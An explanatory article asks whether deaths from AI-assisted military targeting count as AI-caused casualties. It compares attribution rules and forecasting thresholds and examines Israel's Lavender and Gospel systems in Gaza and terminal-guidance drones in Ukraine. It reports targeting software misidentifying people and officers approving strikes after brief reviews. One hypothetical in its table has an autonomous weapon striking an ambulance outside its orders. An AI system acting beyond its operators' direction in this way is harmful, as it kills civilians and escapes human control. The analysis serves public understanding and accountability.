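# Do deaths from AI-assisted military targeting count as AI-caused casualties?

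## What is being counted, and why the answer varies

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose people and buildings as targets, and steer drones over the last stretch of their flight. Thousands of people have died in strikes that such software helped plan. The best known are strikes in Gaza on people whom the Israeli system Lavender had scored as threats. Forecasters still treat the first mass killing by AI as a future event. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In 2025, the site's users put the probability of such an event at 80%.

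The answer varies because people use different rules for counting. An AI-assisted death is one in a strike where AI helped to find, choose or hit the target, whoever is to blame. An AI-caused death is one that somebody attributes to AI under a stated rule. Counting either kind requires knowing how an army carried out its strikes, but counting AI-caused deaths also requires choosing a rule, and the rules in use give different results for most of what happens in war.

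### The steps of a strike

The US Army divides a strike into four stages (decide, detect, deliver and assess), while joint forces tend to use six (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), as Jesse Crifasi, a retired artillery targeting officer, explains in the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*. In plain terms, a strike has six steps, and militaries can use AI at any of them.

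1. Gather data. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted calls produce far more material than analysts can look through. Software can label vehicles in video or search messages for names and places. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe a product from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, filters music and noise out of intercepted audio, translates the Russian speech and reduces it to bullet points.
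2. Find a target. An analyst picks out a person, vehicle or building worth attacking, or software does so by matching patterns in the data and ranking the results.
3. Confirm it. The attacker checks that the target is what it seems to be and that the law allows an attack on it. AI can compare an image or a signal with stored examples.
4. Approve. A commander weighs the military gain against the civilians likely to die, then authorises the strike or refuses it. Where software has proposed the target, this is the step called human approval. AI may have supplied the estimate of civilian harm or suggested which weapon to use.
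5. Fire. A crew launches the weapon. Software on board may steer it, and in some weapons may also pick what it hits.
6. Assess. Analysts judge from images and other reports what the strike destroyed and whom it killed, and AI can help them read the images. Armies have traditionally put much less work into checking for harm to civilians than into checking for damage to the enemy, so this step also limits what anyone can later count.

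The third step, confirming the target, involves several tasks. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four. The attacker must gather information, judge its reliability, decide the target's legal status, and establish that the thing about to be hit is the one that passed the earlier checks. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but the attacker must still establish that the shape on a sensor is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

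Choosing a target is a long process of filtering. In NATO's version, political guidance first sets which kinds of target may be considered. Analysts then find candidates, build files on them, test the intelligence and rank them by priority. By the time an officer approves a strike, other people and perhaps several pieces of software have already narrowed the options. The officer may also rely too heavily on the software's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The fact that a human approved a strike therefore doesn't show how much software shaped the earlier steps.

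### What the human still does

Systems used at different steps of the targeting process leave different tasks to people, and much of the disagreement over counting comes from treating them as the same. Wood and colleagues would avoid the term "AI" in these debates as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another.

A target-recommendation system sorts intelligence data and proposes people or places to strike. It is a type of decision-support system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these systems as software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. Some only summarise reports or plan supplies. With a target-recommendation system, a human still approves each strike. The definition applies however closely that person checks, from a careful review of the evidence to a glance at a screen.

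Terminal guidance is used during the strike itself, after a human has chosen the target. Onboard software holds the drone on the target during the last part of the flight, often because jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot. The software therefore affects whether the drone hits the target.

Once a human has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that crews can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar signals, compares each one with a library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a matching radar, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that enemy radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be, but no person picks the particular radar that the Harpy destroys.

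On this account, an autonomous weapon chooses its specific target itself, while a weapon with terminal guidance follows a target that a person has chosen. A drone that stays on a tank its pilot has marked is using terminal guidance, but one that searches a valley for any tank is an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws the line in about the same place. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), excludes decision-support tools and weapons whose only autonomy lies in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets. Wood and colleagues use a looser definition. They discuss "last mile" autonomy as the most constrained form of autonomous weapon, and include both weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people and drones that take over when the link fails, though they concede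 that many of these drones are not properly autonomous weapons. "Last mile" targeting in a sales brochure may therefore mean either terminal guidance or an autonomous weapon.

Governments have not agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. Negotiators in Geneva spent two years debating whether the definition should cover weapons that "select and engage" targets or ones that "identify, select and engage" them. The talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

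Deaths from autonomous weapons and deaths involving AI only partly overlap. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes landmines, which are triggered by a sensor and need no AI. It doesn't cover a bomb that a pilot drops on a software-generated target, even though AI contributed to the death. Legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, and Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that decision support has had little attention by comparison. According to the ICRC, armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator who can step in. Activists at the Geneva talks said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed. For now, a count limited to AI-driven autonomous weapons would be small and would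 miss nearly all of the thousands of AI-assisted strikes.

### Three meanings of "caused by AI"

In the loosest sense, a death is AI-caused if AI contributed to it. The usual check is a but-for test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses this test to decide what enters the database's catalogue of AI harms, and does not require the system to be the sole or dominant cause. A strike would meet the test if, for example, software put a house on a target list, an officer approved the strike, and the family inside would have lived had the house not been on the list.

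The test can be hard to apply in war. Without the software, an army might have bombed the same house a week later, or a different house. The army may also keep its records secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software produced a new name or only repeated one that analysts already had. Atherton and McGregor make the test workable by asking about the specific harm and requiring only "probably", but an editor still has to judge what the army would otherwise have done.

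A stricter meaning is that AI was the primary cause. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini uses this rule in a forecasting question on the betting site Manifold, *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, and explains it as a matter of who is legally or morally at fault. In his example, AI is the primary cause if an AI system designs a bridge, no human reviews the design, and the bridge falls down, but not if an engineer works with an AI system known to make mistakes and reviews its output. Human approval of a strike looks much like the engineer's review, so the primary-cause rule tends to leave out deaths from target-recommendation systems. It is unclear under this rule whether a hurried approval counts as a review.

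Under the last meaning, a death is AI-caused when the AI acted against human direction or without it. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Metaculus questions that require the AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters that result from human orders or from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Under another Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a strike by AI-led military hardware would qualify if its operators did not intend it. An example is a drone that is sent to attack a radar station but attacks a hospital instead.

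"Against" and "without" mean different things here. An autonomous weapon that works exactly as its designers planned picks each target without further direction, but its behavior is expected. Five hypothetical strikes show how much the meanings differ.

| Strike | AI contributed | AI was the primary cause | AI acted against or without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software lists a fighter's house; an officer approves; the family dies too | Yes, if the house would otherwise have escaped | No, on the usual reading | No |
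| Software mistakes a bakery for an arms depot; an officer approves | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| A pilot picks a truck; terminal guidance holds the drone on it through jamming | Yes, if the drone would have missed | No | No |
| An autonomous weapon finds and hits a truck of the type its operators wanted | Yes | Disputed | Without, but not against |
| An autonomous weapon hits an ambulance outside its orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

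Everyone would count the ambulance case. The bakery case is harder because the software made the mistake and an officer did not catch it. If the officer ought to have caught it, the death looks like human negligence and is not counted under the Metaculus wording. If no reasonable officer could have caught it, the case for blaming the software is much stronger. The first strike in the table is the closest to the intended use of target-recommendation systems, and it counts only under the but-for test.

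### Databases, forecasts and thresholds

These meanings are used in particular instruments. One is the incident database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, which editors compile from news reports, court filings and similar documents. Each entry is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, as that database defines it. Because one entry may cover a single death or hundreds, the number of entries doesn't directly measure the number of dead.

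A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities, sometimes by betting real or play money. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Strangers may have to apply those rules years later, so question writers try to leave little to argue about. A question with the headline "Will AI kill 100 people?" can have criteria that exclude most of the ways AI might do so.

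Many such questions, and some laws, also set a death threshold, the number of deaths at which the forecast comes true or the legal definition applies, and these thresholds vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, set the threshold for a major AI-driven harm event at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Metaculus has a 1,000-death version of its 100-death question. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths as an example of a catastrophic outcome.

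A threshold usually comes with a limit on what can be added together. Carlini's question covers deaths within three days, and the Manifold question about 100 lives covers a single event and excludes cumulative damage. Under such limits, a campaign that kills thousands of people over many months, one household at a time, may never reach 100, even if everyone agrees that AI caused every death.

No single rule is correct, because people count for different reasons. Someone studying what AI does to civilians in war needs the but-for test, or something close to it, and needs the deaths added up across strikes. That total would still be a gross figure, because it would not subtract any deaths that AI prevented. A court deciding who should pay or go to prison has to consider fault. A forecaster worried about losing control of AI learns little from a strike that went as its commanders ordered, even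 if it killed many people.

Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller AI disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such disasters are often called warning shots because they alert people to the risk of a larger one. The respondents also named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a likely source of the first 50-death event, behind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Armies already use both autonomous and AI-assisted systems, so whether that event has already happened depends on whether the question counts strikes that a human approved.

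## Gaza: target lists produced by Lavender and the Gospel

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023. Most accounts of how AI shaped the bombing that followed discuss three Israeli systems. Two of them recommend targets. Lavender scores people by how closely they resemble known militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to strike. The third, Where's Daddy?, only tracks the locations of people already on a target list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have come home.

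Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject their central claims.

### How Lavender scores people

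According to the officers, Lavender is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Its developers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

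Some of the characteristics Lavender used to rate people are known. Lavender came from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, whose commander published a book in 2021 explaining how to build a "target machine". The book doesn't mention Lavender, but it lists signs that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people who knew Lavender later gave the Washington Post a similar list and added that a mention in Hamas files could also raise the rating. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press (AP), for an investigation published in February 2025, that family ties also counted, such as having a father who was a known militant and had been in prison.

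None of this shows that a person is a fighter. Gazans change phones and addresses constantly in wartime, often because of the bombing. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative once owned. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the Israeli tools relied on faulty data and approximations.

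The training data may have made such mistakes more likely. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If a classifier's examples of militants include civil defence workers, it will give high scores to other people who make similar calls. People checking its accuracy later could miss the problem if they used the same loose definition of an operative.

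Someone must choose a cut-off score before anyone is put on a list. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom the army identifies only as "Col. Yoav", said in a 2023 lecture that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that during the war, on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold because commanders kept shouting for more targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which had the six officers' accounts before publication, reports that four of them said the list held 37,000 people at its peak.

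US and Israeli estimates before the war put the armed wing of Hamas at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for part of the difference between those estimates and the length of Lavender's list. But B. also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The length of the list therefore depended on how the army chose to define an operative as well as on the data.

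### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed private homes only to target senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find his address and find out when he was home. After October 7, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. This put tens of thousands of people on the list, far too many for the old procedure.

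At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had marked 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the software had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

The one remaining check on suspected junior militants was for the officer to confirm that the target was a man, usually from his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. This check would catch a woman flagged because of her phone, but not a militant's brother or son. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a relative or some other man, and the army bombed that man at home with his family.

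Automation bias partly explains the short reviews. B. said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the AP that some people might be lazy and others afraid to go against the machine and be wrong. But the officers also said their superiors had told them no further check was necessary, which would make the short reviews a matter of policy as much as of bias. Neither explanation settles whether a person who reviews a name for 20 seconds is still the cause of the death.

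The army then had to locate the target. It could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house, and programs such as Where's Daddy? tracked thousands of people at once. When the software detected a targeted man at home, it alerted an officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers said the army preferred to strike at home because people were easiest to find there. One of them added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative after the number of attacks had dropped.

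The alert could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. In one case that +972 Magazine reported, officers understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m., but he and his family had moved to another house before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

Another program estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. Because displaced families often shelter together, an estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong about a particular house. The sources said the army no longer watched houses to check how many people were inside, and one recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families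 were hiding in it.

Officers compared the estimate with a limit the army had set in advance. Two sources said that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and rose again. An American general who had helped run the air war against Islamic State said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians had required special permission from the head of US Central Command. To save its expensive bombs, the Israeli army mostly attacked junior suspects with unguided ones, which destroyed the whole house.

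For senior commanders the limit was much higher, and on several occasions the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill one commander. B. said officers knew the December 2, 2023 strike on the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said the army authorised killing about 300 civilians in the October 17 strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. These are among the deadliest strikes in the investigation, but it does not report that Lavender identified either commander. Lavender was useful mainly for finding people Israeli intelligence had not been following.

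### The Gospel and the supply of targets

Israel first used the Gospel before the war, in an 11-day campaign against Hamas in 2021. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), which draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, the system processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb. These include private homes where suspected militants live, so its output overlaps with Lavender's. The Washington Post's sources described the Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from several other algorithms for analysts to query. More than one program may therefore contribute to a single strike.

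Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new machine produced 100 in a day. But the number of targets the army struck did not rise immediately. The daily rates in this table are +972's totals divided by the length of each campaign.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
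| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | about 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | about 103 to 122 |
| 2021, first use of the Gospel | 1,500 | 11 | about 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | about 429 |

Israel struck targets no faster in 2021, with the Gospel, than in 2008 or 2012 without it. The rate jumped in 2023, when the army also relaxed its rules on whom it could attack and how many civilians it could kill. The software seems to have changed how long a campaign could go on. According to officers who served at the time, the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months.

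The sources said people checked the Gospel's suggestions but did not have to spend long on each. One source who worked in the army's target-producing division compared it to a factory where superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

Many of the buildings on the list could have been put there without AI. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets Israel bombed were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and government offices. Three intelligence sources said Israel hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Israel had bombed such buildings since 2014, and a former intelligence official said anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find something of Hamas's in it.

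### The Israeli military's account

The fullest official description is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. Being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. The document says the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might look into. The analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A commander then weighs the military advantage of that particular attack against the likely civilian harm and decides whether to strike. IDF rules do not allow commanders to approve strikes by category.

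In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It later told the Washington Post, in an article that the NZ Herald carried, that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

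The two accounts agree on more than the tone of the IDF's denials suggests. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023, an IDF spokesperson credited the Gospel with "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Both accounts also say that a person approved each strike. They disagree about whether Lavender makes predictions about people and about how much its output was checked.

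The evidence on the first point favours the officers' account. The slides from Col. Yoav's lecture show a system that takes in data on known Hamas members and rates other Palestinians by how closely they resemble those members. The AP's source, who had used Lavender, said it ranked people from 0 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and the Washington Post's three sources also described a likelihood score. The IDF may be using "identifies" or "predicts" in a narrow sense in its denial, but it has not explained how the denial fits with its own officer's lecture.

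The evidence about checking is weaker. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both could be accurate if units ignored the rules, or if commanders interpreted an "independent examination" very loosely. But no published document confirms the 20-second check, and the officers' accounts conflict on timing. The army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. One of the six, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior suspects came before the army gave up detailed checks, and Lavender's part in it was smaller than the investigation implies.

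*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. It says the evidence nevertheless suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### What a 10% error rate means

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it wrongly marked about 3,700:

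37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The 90% figure has to mean that nine in ten people on the list belonged there, not that Lavender was right about 90% of all Gazans. If Lavender had wrongly flagged one in ten of the more than two million Gazans who were not militants, the list would have held over 200,000 names. The figure also doesn't measure how many militants the software missed.

The estimate of 3,700 is rough even if the officers reported the test accurately. The sample was only "several hundred" names, and if it was 300, sampling error would put the true error rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The test also covered the list only as it stood on one day. Lowering the cut-off adds people who look less like known militants, so the error rate was probably higher when the list was longest. The test measured links to Hamas, which is a looser standard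 than membership of its armed wing. A source critical of the system asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative.

The 3,700 figure is not the number of people killed by mistake, though some writers treat it as such. The true number could be much lower or much higher.

It could be lower because the army did not strike everyone on the list. The army left junior suspects in high-rises alone because striking them would have required an expensive bomb, and it called off some attacks because expected civilian deaths exceeded the limit. E. said the campaign against junior militants ended early, and another officer spoke of always having "another 36,000 waiting". B. said the army "took out thousands of people" in this way, which suggests that it struck a fraction of the list, though nobody has said what fraction.

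The number could be higher because bombs that hit houses kill families. The 3,700 would not include most of the civilians killed in these strikes, who could have died even if every name on the list had been right. An officer whom +972 calls A. gave the example of one Hamas member in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children. If Lavender identifies that man correctly, the strike still kills ten civilians, but none of their deaths count towards its error rate. The error rate also leaves out deaths that occur when the target has left and the strike kills his neighbours.

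Multiplying the number of strikes by the permitted 15 or 20 civilians does not give a reliable death toll either. Two thousand strikes that each killed 15 civilians would have killed 30,000 people, but Gaza's health ministry reported about 15,000 deaths of all kinds in the first six weeks of the war. The limit was the most an officer could accept, and most strikes must have killed fewer people, unless there were far fewer strikes than B. suggests.

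### Reporting from 2025 onwards

The AP later reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the October 7 attack. The investigation drew on internal Microsoft data and interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army. The military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then compared the results with its own targeting systems. The commercial models are less directly involved in a strike than Lavender is, because they process the evidence that other software and analysts use to choose a target.

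These systems can still introduce errors. An intelligence officer told the AP that the Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher is also the word for "payment". In one case the software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. People who had merely talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. The same officer found that the system had linked several people to militancy only because their files contained a spreadsheet titled "finals", which was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students.

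He caught both mistakes, and the AP does not report that either led to a death. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), whose machine-written summary lists high school students among the victims of wrongful targeting. Three months after the AP's report, according to Fortune, Microsoft said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

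The AP also looked at a strike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three sisters, aged 10, 12 and 14, and their grandmother as they fled by car. A source who knew of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had probably picked out a residence, other intelligence could have placed a suspect there, and a car then left the house. People in the target room would have decided to strike the car. The error could have arisen at any of these steps. An IDF spokesperson denied that the military had used AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

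In April 2025 the New York Times reported on several AI tools that Israel had tried out in Gaza, including facial recognition and a chatbot that could analyse Arabic messages. Another was an audio tool that worked out roughly where Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, was making phone calls. Israel bombed the area, in the Jabalia refugee camp, on October 31, 2023. Airwars (2023), a group that investigates civilian deaths from air strikes, counts between 126 and 143 civilians killed, including 69 children. Israel has confirmed the strike and said Biari was the target.

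### Gaza's death toll and the share of fighters

Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had counted 33,000 dead by April 2024. Its total passed 70,000 in late November 2025, several weeks after a ceasefire began. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians. Israel has publicly disputed the ministry's figures, but +972 reports that the Israeli army relied on them almost exclusively in the first months of the war.

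In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. That was about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths the Gaza health ministry had counted by then. The IDF called the published figures incorrect. The share of fighters could be higher, since Israel may have killed some whom it never identified. Israeli officials have publicly claimed totals of up to 20,000, which would bring the share to about 38%.

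Neither percentage measures the effect of AI, because the toll includes people killed by tanks, artillery and ground troops, and by air strikes on targets that analysts had known about for years. One would expect a high share of civilians among the dead when family homes are bombed, but the generous limits on civilian deaths would have had that effect with or without Lavender.

### Which deaths can be tied to an AI recommendation

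Together, the officers' accounts suggest that strikes on people whom Lavender had marked killed many civilians, probably thousands. Nobody has published a list of those strikes, and the army may not have one that includes the dead. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after an assassination to learn who had died. The sources said that, to save time, the army dropped this step for junior militants. It learned from the air force whether the building had collapsed, but often did not know whether the target was dead.

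Casualty records do little to show which deaths resulted from AI-generated targets. UN figures for the first month of the war show that 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. This fits the officers' description of bombing people at home, but it doesn't show which houses came from Lavender, which from the Gospel and which from an analyst's old files. On October 22, 2023, a strike on a house in Deir al-Balah killed 21 members of the family of the journalist Ahmed Alnaouq, none of them militants according to +972. Outsiders can't tell whether Lavender marked someone in the house by mistake, a militant used a phone that the army linked to the house, or an officer had the wrong address.

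The link between a particular AI tool and particular deaths is clearest in the Biari strike. Those deaths are AI-assisted because the tool helped Israeli commanders find Biari. The commanders already wanted to kill him, so the deaths did not follow from an AI recommendation. In the Lebanese case, the evidence for a link is one officer's reconstruction of what probably happened.

The same officer told the AP that AI had helped to pinpoint all of the army's targets over the previous three years. If that is literally true, every death in an Israeli strike on a planned target during that time involved AI-assisted targeting. But the claim comes from one anonymous officer, and "helped" could mean anything from proposing the target to finding one old message in an archive.

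The but-for test gives a clearer answer for some groups of strikes than for others, and it favours counting the strikes on junior militants. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked such people before the war and did not know who they were. Without Lavender the army could hardly have listed tens of thousands of them within weeks, so many of the families killed in these strikes would probably have lived, at least for a time. The army was short of analysts' time, even if, as the IDF says, its tools provide no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise have reached. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200 had complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

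The case is much weaker for the high-rises, which the army had bombed before it had the Gospel, and for senior commanders, whom Israeli intelligence already followed. Even for the junior militants, Lavender was only one of the necessary causes of the deaths. Commanders decided to attack low-ranking men, to strike them in their homes and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of them. If they had kept the limit on civilian deaths at zero, as American commanders often did for low-level targets in the war against Islamic State, the same list of 37,000 names would have led to far fewer deaths.

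## Ukraine: drones that find or follow targets by themselves

The Israeli systems were used before an officer approved a strike. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI more often steers a small drone through the last seconds of its flight, after a person has chosen the target. Both armies have also begun trying out drones that pick their own targets. Outsiders rarely know whether either kind of software contributed to a given death.

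### Why software took over the end of the flight

Much of the fighting involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry explosives. The pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A radio link carries the video and the pilot's commands, so an enemy can defeat the drone by jamming the link with radio noise. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video just as the drone nears its target.

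Hills and buildings also block the signal. The video can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team, came away disillusioned with ordinary FPV drones and called them "highly susceptible" to jamming.

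Russian pilots have the same trouble. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) attributes Russia's move beyond remote control to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses of equipment. One remedy is to fly the drone on a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but the cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. Software on a small onboard computer avoids the cable's weight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module, a camera and a circuit board, costs $50 to $100.

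### How terminal guidance works

The designs differ in detail, but an attack usually goes like this.

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by radio and searches the video for something to attack.
2. On seeing a truck, say, the pilot places a box on the screen over it and flips a switch. This is the lock, and it is the moment at which a person chooses the target.
3. The software looks for the same truck in each new frame of video. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the aircraft, while a neural network (a program that has learned from examples) keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.
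4. The drone steers itself at the target. If the radio link still works, the pilot can adjust the course slightly. If jamming has cut the link, the drone carries on alone.
5. The drone hits the target, or something near it, and explodes.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) described a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot locked the drone onto an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. In a rival company's test, the pilot locked onto a tree and took back control just before the drone reached it.

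A pilot who has lost the link can't do that. *Ukraine Becomes World's AI Weapons Laboratory* (2026), a journalist's account from Ukraine reposted by ZeroHedge, reports that modules of the kind the rival company NORDA Dynamics builds can fly a drone in radio silence for the last half mile to two miles at roughly 100 miles per hour. At that speed the software controls the drone for 18 to 72 seconds, and nobody can call off the attack if a family walks up to the truck in that time.

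Software that follows a target may not identify what the target is. The guidance program on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, tracks an object that moves and stands out from its background. According to Bondar, it doesn't classify the object as a tank or anything else. If it lost a truck it was following and started tracking a passing bus, it couldn't detect the error.

A drone that searches for its own target works much like the radar-hunting Harpy, except that it checks camera images for the types of object its operators have listed. This is a small technical step from terminal guidance. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR can already detect infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks by itself and lock onto them from a kilometre away, and its maker told CSIS that it wanted to progress to full autonomy.

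Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, sorts drones into five levels. Level one is terminal guidance, and at level two the drone also times the release of a bomb. At level three the drone, rather than a person, selects a target inside a defined zone and decides to strike. Levels four and five add navigation to the area and automatic take-off and landing.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

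CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though its own ranges imply a 3.5- to eightfold one. The numbers come from people who fly or sell the drones, and no controlled trial supports them. "Success" is also a loose term, because the drone will probably reach the tank or trench but may not hit the part that would destroy it or kill the crew. Public figures from 2026 mostly cover how many drones flew and what they cost, not how often they hit.

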